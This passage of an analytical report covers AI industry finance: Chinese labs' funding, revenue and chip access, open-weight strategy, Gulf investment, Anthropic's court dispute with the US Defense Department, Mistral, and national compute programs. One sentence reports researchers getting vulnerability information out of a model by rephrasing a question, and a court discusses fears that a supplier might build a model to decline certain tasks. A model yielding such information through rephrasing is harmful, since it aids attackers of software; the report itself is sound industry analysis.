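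Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, depends on private investors, who valued it at about $4 billion at the end of 2025 and $50 billion in August 2026. Some of the money comes indirectly from the state. WireScreen (2026), which researches the ownership of Chinese companies, traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies. It also found that Tencent had invested in all five of the start-ups it calls "AI tigers" and Alibaba in three. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6%, although the two companies' models compete. Google similarly owns part of its competitor Anthropic.

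MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) raised money by going public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Together with DeepSeek and Moonshot, they brought in 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of the year, compared with about 9 billion yuan of private funding in all of 2025. These figures come from Rhodium's study, as summarized in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Anthropic raised more than twice as much in its May round as the four Chinese labs did in those eight months.

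Investors also pay more per dollar of revenue for Chinese labs than for American ones. Rhodium put DeepSeek's valuation at 163 times its annualized revenue, Moonshot's at 50 times and Z.ai's at 46 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. A fall in share prices would therefore seriously hurt labs with few other ways to raise money.

### How six firms earn a tenth as much as two

*How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that six leading Chinese firms had annualized AI revenue of $11 billion, about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion.

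| Developer | Annualized AI revenue | Main source of capital |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | Its video and advertising businesses |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | Its shopping and cloud businesses, new shares |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | Hong Kong listing |
| Moonshot | About $1 billion | Private investors |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion | A hedge fund, then outside investors |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | Hong Kong listing |

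Rhodium arrived at a similar total, $10.7 billion for seven companies, but put DeepSeek at only $0.5 billion. The two studies give the same figures for ByteDance and Alibaba, so they probably share some sources, and their similar totals are weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

According to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese summary of Epoch AI's study, the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models. Alibaba reported $1.82 billion of revenue from AI-related products in the second quarter, or $7.3 billion annualized, three times its figure in the table. Using that number would raise the six firms' total to about $16 billion, or 15% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The 10% figure is a reasonable measure of model sales, but it leaves out much of the largest companies' AI revenue.

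Wu and Ho sorted the revenue into five channels. The first is consumer apps, which have huge audiences but earn little. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users and DeepSeek's app about 130 million. In the first nine months of 2025, 6% of MiniMax's app users paid, a slightly larger share than at ChatGPT, but the apps' gross margin was only 4.7%. Low prices are part of the reason. A standard plan for Hailuo, MiniMax's video generator, costs as little as 55 yuan a month (about $8), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. However, MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so its figures are a poor guide to what consumers in China will pay.

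The second channel is API access, which is how ByteDance earns much of its model revenue. API margins vary widely between labs. Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek's gross margin on its V4 models at 70% to 80%, while Z.ai's API margin was 24.6% in the first half of 2026.

The third is custom work for companies and governments. In 2025 Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, at a margin of about 49%. Each installation needs its own engineers, so costs rise with the number of customers. Z.ai therefore decided to shrink the business, and in the first half of 2026 these installations provided 13.5% of revenue. Z.ai accepted a lower margin and grew much faster. Its annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to the news site ifeng (凤凰网).

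License fees, the fourth channel, are new and largely untested. The fifth is the extra business that models bring to a company's other products, which a start-up that makes only models doesn't get. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing services earned $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. ByteDance gains through advertising. Its Seedance model makes short video dramas much cheaper to produce, and about 128,000 of them came out in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025. The producers then buy ads on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, to find viewers. An industry source told Epoch AI that this spending peaked at about 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day.

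### Which chips Chinese labs can get

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. In 2026 the argument was mostly about the H200, an older Nvidia chip that calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), H200s bound for China passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff under an arrangement between President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

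Deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, although more Chinese buyers had American licenses by then (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China was also approving imports case by case. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. A full allowance would equal about 6% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

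Huang resigned in November, and on November 17 the acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia would no longer sell H200s in China. The US government still allowed the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), so in early December the obstacle to sales was Nvidia's own decision.

The same week, the US Commerce Department restricted the main alternative, renting American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that suppliers now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license, because officials fear buyers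 there will pass them on. The rule took effect on November 19. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay, which may apply only to the data center requirement. If so, Chinese labs have until about mid-February 2027 before that requirement applies.

Nobody has published how much capacity Chinese labs rent abroad, so the effect of the rule is hard to predict. Alibaba may have the most to lose because, according to Rhodium Group, it has better access to overseas data centers than Tencent. Alibaba also designs its own chips. Tencent's capital expenditure fell in 2025 because it couldn't get enough accelerators, while spending boomed elsewhere in the industry.

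Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's chips, fill part of the gap. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, increased its supply in 2026. But export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so SMIC has to print fine circuits with older equipment, which takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory.

### What job postings reveal about each lab's shortages

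In job postings, labs have to describe the problems they want new employees to solve. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) used these descriptions to study six companies in June 2026. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the findings.

| Company | What its postings show | Likely constraint |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Engineers to speed up models on Nvidia GPUs, with some roles favoring experience of Ascend and Cambricon | Depends on Nvidia and is preparing to need it less |
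| Z.ai | Business sales staff, including for the US market, and a team that trained an image model on domestic chips | Chips, and customers who pay well |
| Moonshot | Buyers of both cloud capacity and data centers | Can't get enough compute from one source |
| MiniMax | Staff for its own data centers, and marketing jobs in many countries | Compute, and low prices in its home market |
| DeepSeek | A data center job in Inner Mongolia, and one sales job out of 47 | Compute more than sales |
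| Alibaba | Work on robots, wearable devices and car assistants | Can afford to pursue several projects at once |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Z.ai trained its GLM-Image model entirely on domestic chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters. The company's largest models probably have 10 to 100 times as many.

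A month later the food delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors, according to Fortune (2026). That weakens the conclusion about pre-training, at least as a claim about what is possible. It doesn't show that domestic chips were the cheaper or faster choice, since Meituan may have been unable to buy enough foreign ones.

Postings also can't show how many chips a company has. Wu and colleagues looked for evidence of foreign cloud capacity and found none, but companies may just prefer not to advertise it.

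### Doing more with each chip

Labs short of chips can use a mixture-of-experts design, as DeepSeek does, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Producing a token takes roughly two calculations for every parameter in use, so a model that uses all of its one trillion parameters needs about 2 trillion calculations per token. If it uses only 40 billion, it needs about 80 billion calculations, or one twenty-fifth as many.

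Mixture-of-experts designs, which American labs also use, reduce computation but not memory, because the chips still have to store all of the model's trillion parameters. The designs therefore help more with China's shortage of fast processors than with its shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

Labs can also save on experiments by learning from competitors, through published research or distillation. According to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its models on a large scale, having earlier complained about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

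Cheaper models let Chinese labs charge lower prices, which have attracted heavy use. In the week to November 22, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, their 30th consecutive week in the lead, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter's figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market because large companies usually buy from OpenAI and Anthropic directly or through a cloud company. But they do show that many developers will choose a Chinese model when switching is easy.

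### Why a lab would give its model away

Most leading Chinese labs publish the weights of their models, which lets other companies sell access to the same models. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price on August 26, 2026, and published the model's weights the same day. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it. By September 15 there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Over those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22%. The number of tokens Z.ai processed fell by 70%, although total use of the model grew by 17%.

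Suppose that publishing the weights multiplies a model's total use by a, and that the lab keeps a share s of that use. If prices stay the same, the lab's own sales change by a factor of

a × s.

The lab sells as much as it would with a closed model only if a is at least 1 ÷ s. At a share of 22%, total use would have to be 4.5 times what a closed model would attract. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, so it would need 12.5 times as much use. Openness may well increase use that much for an unknown lab, which might otherwise have hardly any customers, but this is much less likely for a famous one.

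A company that sells cloud computing also earns money from free models, because customers who run them still have to rent chips. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, says the open-source ecosystem creates more demand for Alibaba's cloud. This works best if customers run Alibaba's models on Alibaba's cloud, but they are free to run them anywhere.

Publishing weights may also suit a lab that lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants to use its models. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, which leaves less than 30% for its app and API customers. Other companies run its models on chips that DeepSeek doesn't have to buy and, in some cases, couldn't legally import. DeepSeek loses the revenue from those companies' customers, but it could not have served all of them itself.

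Other benefits of open models are harder to value in money. Foreign companies can accept a Chinese model more easily if they can download it and run it on their own servers, because they then avoid sending data to China. Siemens and other European firms have experimented with such models, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Outside engineers also improve the software for free, as they did for Meta's Llama. Published work helps with recruitment, and Z.ai's job postings mention the models it has open-sourced. A model that developers talk about can also impress investors. Moonshot's valuation grew more than tenfold in eight months, though it is unclear how much of that was due to its open models.

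Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls the long-term viability of these strategies uncertain. Labs have started looking for ways to keep the benefits of openness while collecting more of the revenue. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a license that required a separate agreement with any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million. Moonshot was reportedly seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3. It may struggle to enforce such terms, because American copyright usually requires a human author and courts haven't settled whether it covers model weights. Z.ai has instead negotiated revenue-sharing deals with cloud companies, including Amazon.

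Labs can also protect revenue by delaying the publication of a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4, so for twelve days no other host could offer the model. Z.ai's experience suggests that this period of exclusivity is valuable.

#### Alibaba's closed flagship

In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights private. Alibaba claims the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

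Alibaba had less reason than before to release its models for free. Qwen was already well known, so another free model would add less to its reputation than the first ones had. Alibaba could also earn more from a stronger model by being the only company to offer it, and it needed money after its profit had fallen by three-quarters and it had sold new shares to pay for chips. If Qwen4-Max is as good as Alibaba says, publishing it would also have given competitors a strong model to build on for free.

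This is a smaller retreat from openness than it looks, because Alibaba had already kept earlier models in its Max series closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, while publishing many smaller ones. A company can attract developers with free models and charge for its best one, as long as the free models are good enough that developers want to use them.

### How far behind the best models are

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. He used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

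Other measurements show longer gaps. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and the best open model in that field was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

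Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly because they depend on which closed model a new open one is judged to have matched. One commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind if it matched a group of models from November 2025, and eight or nine months behind if it matched Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. Estimates based on public models also exclude any models that labs hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

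### Whether scarcity helped

A June 2026 commentary in Fortune describes China's AI companies as "leaner by necessity". On this view, labs with few chips had to find efficient methods that richer competitors could ignore. The best evidence for this view is the small gap between open and closed models. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says the gap is usually 6 to 18 months and considers its stability remarkable given the open labs' much smaller budgets.

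A rough calculation shows how remarkable. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute in 2025 as Z.ai did, if Z.ai kept up its first-half pace. If a lab's progress depended only on its research spending, and spending tripled every year, Z.ai would be behind by

ln(23) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.9 years.

Z.ai's actual gap is well under a year. Some of the difference comes from efficiency, and some from experiments that a follower can skip. Nobody has separated these effects, so the calculation can't show that scarcity made Z.ai more inventive.

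An efficient method also helps richer labs once they learn of it. If it doubles the useful work from each chip, a lab with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 100,000, and a lab with a million gains the equivalent of another million. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so their American competitors can use them on far more hardware.

Scarcity probably pushed Chinese labs toward efficient designs sooner, but they still seek more compute. ByteDance and Tencent took H200s as soon as both governments allowed it, and start-ups are building data centers to add to the capacity they rent. More chips would let the labs run more experiments and keep more of the customers who now use other companies' servers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the long-run gap more to economics than to ability. That fits the revenue figures, since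 a lab that earns little from a popular model has less to spend on the next one.

### What the gap can tell us about export controls

Huang argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. Critics of export controls can point out that after four years of restrictions, Chinese labs are only months behind. Supporters can answer that Chinese labs might have caught up entirely without the restrictions. The gap doesn't settle the question because nobody knows how Chinese labs would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

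The small gap also fits the view that the controls were too weak to test the idea. Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad, bought some legally and, according to American investigators, obtained others by smuggling.

Rhodium Group thinks finance as well as chips limits Chinese AI spending, so some of the gap with American labs would probably remain without export controls. Test scores also don't measure how many people a lab can serve or how widely companies use its models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns in *Two Loops* (2026) that cheap open models could strengthen Chinese manufacturing even if American models stay technically ahead.

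Tencent's fall in spending is more direct evidence that the controls had an effect, because the company wanted chips and couldn't get them. The November 2026 rules may provide more evidence. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro before Nvidia stopped its sales and before the remote-access rule took effect, so neither affected the three-month gap. If the gap grows during 2027, the loss of rented chips will be one likely cause, but a fall in Chinese share prices could also widen it.

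## Governments as funders, customers and gatekeepers

US export rules limit how many advanced chips Chinese labs can get and give the US government a say over sales to much of the rest of the world. Gulf states invest in American labs and offer sites for their data centers, and the US Defense Department buys those labs' models. European and Asian governments pay for computing because they hope to rely less on American suppliers.

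### Gulf money in American labs

The main Gulf investors are MGX, an Abu Dhabi company set up in 2024 to invest in AI; the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA); and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

| Lab | Gulf investors | Funding rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | $6.6 billion in October 2024, $122 billion in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | QIA, MGX | $13 billion in September 2025 (QIA), $30 billion in February 2026 (both) |
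| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX, QIA, Humain | $6 billion in December 2024, $20 billion in early 2026 |

The amounts are for whole funding rounds, and the funds rarely disclose how much they contributed. An exception is Humain, which announced that it invested $3 billion in xAI. These investors bought minority stakes. All the investors in Anthropic's February 2026 round together received 7.9% of the company, so no single Gulf fund gained much voting power.

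Anthropic took Gulf money reluctantly. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to CNBC. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told employees in a memo, which Wired published, that Anthropic would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest. Competitors were already taking this money, and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

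Amodei raised most of the objections himself. He called enriching authoritarian rulers a real downside of the investment. Investors who might also fund the next round would gain some influence, even without a board seat or a vote. His answer was to accept only financial investments and refuse any further demands. He also expected critics to call Anthropic hypocritical, since he had long argued that democracies should keep control of powerful AI. He replied that a company can support a rule against something and still do it if the rule fails and everyone else goes ahead.

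That last reply is the weakest part of the memo, because every lab can use it to justify almost anything a competitor does. The financial argument has weakened since 2025. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from its listing and the accompanying private sale in November 2026, more than the low end of Amodei's estimate for the whole Middle East. Gulf funds may have bought some of those shares, but Anthropic no longer needs any single fund.

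### Data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In his memo, Amodei opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf because a government could seize the chips in a cluster on its territory or threaten to cut off their power. He treated investments differently because a shareholder has a claim on profits but no such control over the chips.

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could grow to 5 gigawatts. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others joined the Emirati company G42 in planning a one-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centers at least as large as those it builds in the UAE. In November 2025, xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia.

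Gulf states can offer land, cheap energy and patient capital, but they can't make advanced chips, and a data center is worth little to an AI lab without them. The US government has to approve each large purchase. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. At 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips use roughly 70 to 105 megawatts, about a tenth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity. American companies that operate in the Gulf apply for their own licenses, so the total number of approved chips can be higher.

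American officials have worried that chips in the Gulf could end up serving China. War is now a more obvious danger for the labs. In March 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The agreement let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin described what followed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

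That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude would be a danger to national security under the first and essential to it under the second.

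At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The department formalized the supply-chain designation on March 3. A day later, the official negotiating with Amodei wrote to him that "we are very close here".

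Anthropic had said that no punishment would change its position. On March 9 it sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | California district court | Blocks the government's actions while the case continues |
| April 8 | Washington appeals court | Refuses to suspend the designation made under the other law |
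| August 27 | California district court | Rules that the government illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech |
| September 25 | Washington appeals court | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Washington appeals court | Receives Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

Lin found that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. She also held that the law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The department remained free to choose another vendor.

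In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the law for suppliers that might sabotage a product, rather than for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

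The majority's fear makes more sense for future models than for installed ones, because Anthropic can't alter a Claude model already on a military network but does decide how to train the next one. However, the department tests each model before using it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why those tests wouldn't catch a problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more practically that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does much less to justify punishing the supplier's other customers.

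For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to hear the case, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018. By late November, the court had not decided whether to hear it.

### How much leverage a government buyer has

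In court filings in March, Anthropic's executives estimated the company's possible losses. The Standard lists these estimates in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

| Business at risk | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| All expected public-sector business | More than $500 million a year |
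| Sales to defense contractors and similar customers | A loss of 50% to 100% |
| Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 | A loss of "multiple billions of dollars" |

The military's own purchases hardly mattered to Anthropic. Their agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, which is less than the company spent on compute per day in the third quarter, and $150 million is less than 0.5% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

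The billions in possible losses depended on how other customers reacted. One partner switched to a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and over 100 business customers asked how the dispute would affect them. Anthropic had reason to describe the harm in strong terms because it was asking judges to stop it, but the lost sales it described came from specific deals.

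Hegseth's announcement could have done far more damage. Read literally, it would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have military contracts, from selling computing to Anthropic or handling its sales. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* quotes an expert who said such a ban would have been "a death blow". Anthropic told customers that the formal designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts, and Lin later agreed that the law went no further.

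Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, but that doesn't prove the threat was harmless. The California court had blocked the contractor ban by then, so nobody knows how many companies would have obeyed it. According to Nolan, Anthropic still warns investors that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The department's pressure also failed to make Anthropic drop either restriction, and the military had to replace a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, though the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly started using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, so a government with several suppliers can do without one of them more easily than it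 can make that one change its terms.

The government has more power as a regulator than as a customer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic disabled both for everyone to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had gotten information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said competitors' models would reveal the same information. The department later lifted the restrictions.

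This order cut off customers who had no part in any dispute, including developers in India who lost the models overnight. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. The article also suggested that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries, but that Europe had "no real answer".

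### Mistral and the European demand for independence

Mistral is Europe's closest equivalent to the leading AI labs elsewhere. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Meta. In September 2025 the company raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion of that for a stake of about 11%.

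ASML wanted to use Mistral's models in its own products and research, so it is a customer that became a shareholder. It doesn't sell Mistral anything. Mistral's other investors include the French state bank Bpifrance, but also Nvidia and the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Mistral's annualized revenue had passed $400 million, about twenty times that of a year earlier. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, expected revenue of more than €1 billion for 2026. That much revenue would put Mistral roughly level with Moonshot or DeepSeek and would pay for about eleven days of Anthropic's compute.

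Mistral has much less compute than the leading labs. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips, while Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used at least 40,000 equally fast H100s for GPT-4.5. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data center near Paris with 13,800 GB300 chips. If each is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the site has the computing power of about 35,000 H100s, 3% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027.

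Mistral can still win customers who care about more than having the best model. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so a bank or ministry can run a copy on its own servers and keep using it whatever happens to the supplier. The American order of June 2026 could not have switched off such a copy. European buyers also worry that US law lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are in Europe. The French armed forces have a framework agreement to use Mistral's models, and the company also develops models for defense.

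Buying from a European lab wouldn't necessarily protect a military customer from a dispute like Anthropic's. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for defense, so a European lab that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

Mistral is also only partly independent. It depends on Nvidia for chips, which the US government could restrict, and on memory makers in South Korea and the United States. For its European customers, a shortage of the hardware needed to train the next model is a greater risk than losing a model they already run.

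### Public compute and national model programs

South Korea pays companies directly to build models. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, for a program with a budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million). Teams that needed chips got roughly 500 of Nvidia's B200s at first and could later get about 1,000. The goal was a model at least 95% as good as the world's leading ones, and officials planned to eliminate teams as the program went on. In January 2026 they dropped NC AI and Naver. They dropped Naver because it had used part of a model from Alibaba, which suggests the government wanted domestic technology as well as high scores.

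The European Union plans to help fund four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and wants to raise €20 billion for them. Public money would cover up to about a third of the construction and equipment costs, and private investors would have to provide the rest.

The last column compares each budget with Anthropic's compute bill, at the third-quarter rate of $108 million a day.

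| Program | Budget | Chips | Time it would pay for Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's model program | About $380 million | 500 to 1,000 per team | Three and a half days |
| EU gigafactories, public money | Up to about $8 billion | Part of the total below | Two and a half months |
| EU gigafactories, all money | About $23 billion | 400,000 to 500,000 planned | Seven months |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because a data center lasts for years after the EU pays for it. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $23 billion would buy about 0.6 gigawatts, which costs $5 billion a year to own and run, or an eighth of Anthropic's annualized compute bill. That capacity is enough for only about 300,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, so the EU would need more money, or older chips, to meet its own target.

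Neither the EU's budget nor South Korea's could support a lab that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the EU would divide its compute among many users in several countries. A lab that follows the leaders needs far less. Z.ai has stayed within a year of the best American models, and at its first-half pace it would have spent about as much on research compute in 2025 as South Korea's whole program costs. But South Korea is dividing that money among several teams, which leaves each with too little to follow the leaders as closely as Z.ai does, unless companies such as SK Telecom and LG add a lot of their own money.

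These programs have other aims that they can meet on such budgets. South Korea wants models that work well in Korean and that its companies can adapt without permission from an American or Chinese supplier. The EU wants its researchers and start-ups to be able to train models without renting from American cloud providers. Both also want a usable alternative, even one that is a year behind, in case a foreign government restricts access.

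South Korea's largest supply of chips will come from a separate deal. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to provide more than 260,000 GPUs, about 50,000 for the government and most of the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. South Korea also has something to bargain with that France lacks, because Nvidia needs memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

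## How financial dependence affects safety decisions and control of labs

In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Such orders are rare, and a lab usually decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Delay costs money, and critics argue that labs under financial pressure will release models too soon.

A lab owes most of its compute bill under fixed contracts, whether or not it has a new model on sale. A new model will lead its competitors for only a few months, and delaying its release doesn't delay the rival model that overtakes it. Each month of extra safety work before release therefore shortens the period when the model sells best. Lower sales also deter investors, whose money the lab may need for its next model.

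### What a late release could cost

Suppose a lab owes $3.5 billion a month for compute and staff and earns $3 billion a month from its current models. A new model would add $1 billion a month in revenue using chips the lab already pays for. That extra revenue would end six months after the planned release date, when a competitor overtakes the model.

| Over those six months | On time | 60 days late | 90 days late |
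|---|---|---|---|
| Months on sale | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Revenue | $24 billion | $22 billion | $21 billion |
| Compute and staff | $21 billion | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Profit | $3 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |

The longer delay wipes out the profit. Six months is also a generous assumption, since OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 after about three.

The effect on fundraising could be larger. Suppose the lab planned to raise $20 billion just after the release, and investors value it at 20 times its annualized revenue. With the new model on sale, that revenue is $48 billion and the lab is worth $960 billion, so it sells a 2.1% stake. Without the new model, it is worth $720 billion and sells 2.8%. If its value later reaches $960 billion anyway, the extra 0.7% will be worth almost $7 billion, more than twice the lost sales. But investors who understood the reason for the delay would probably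 disregard one weak quarter, and a lab with plenty of cash could wait to raise money.

The example assumes that competitors carry on as planned. If they all waited 60 days too, the new model would still lead for six months, and most of its sales would be delayed rather than lost to competitors.

The 60 and 90 days come from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but the rule he proposed would cost a lab less than the example suggests. The lab could sell a new model immediately and would only be barred from using it to improve later models.

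### What the money can buy

Amodei argues that commercial success can also make AI safer. He says that when a successful lab adopts a careful practice, competitors copy it because they want the same recruits and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the lab in the lead.

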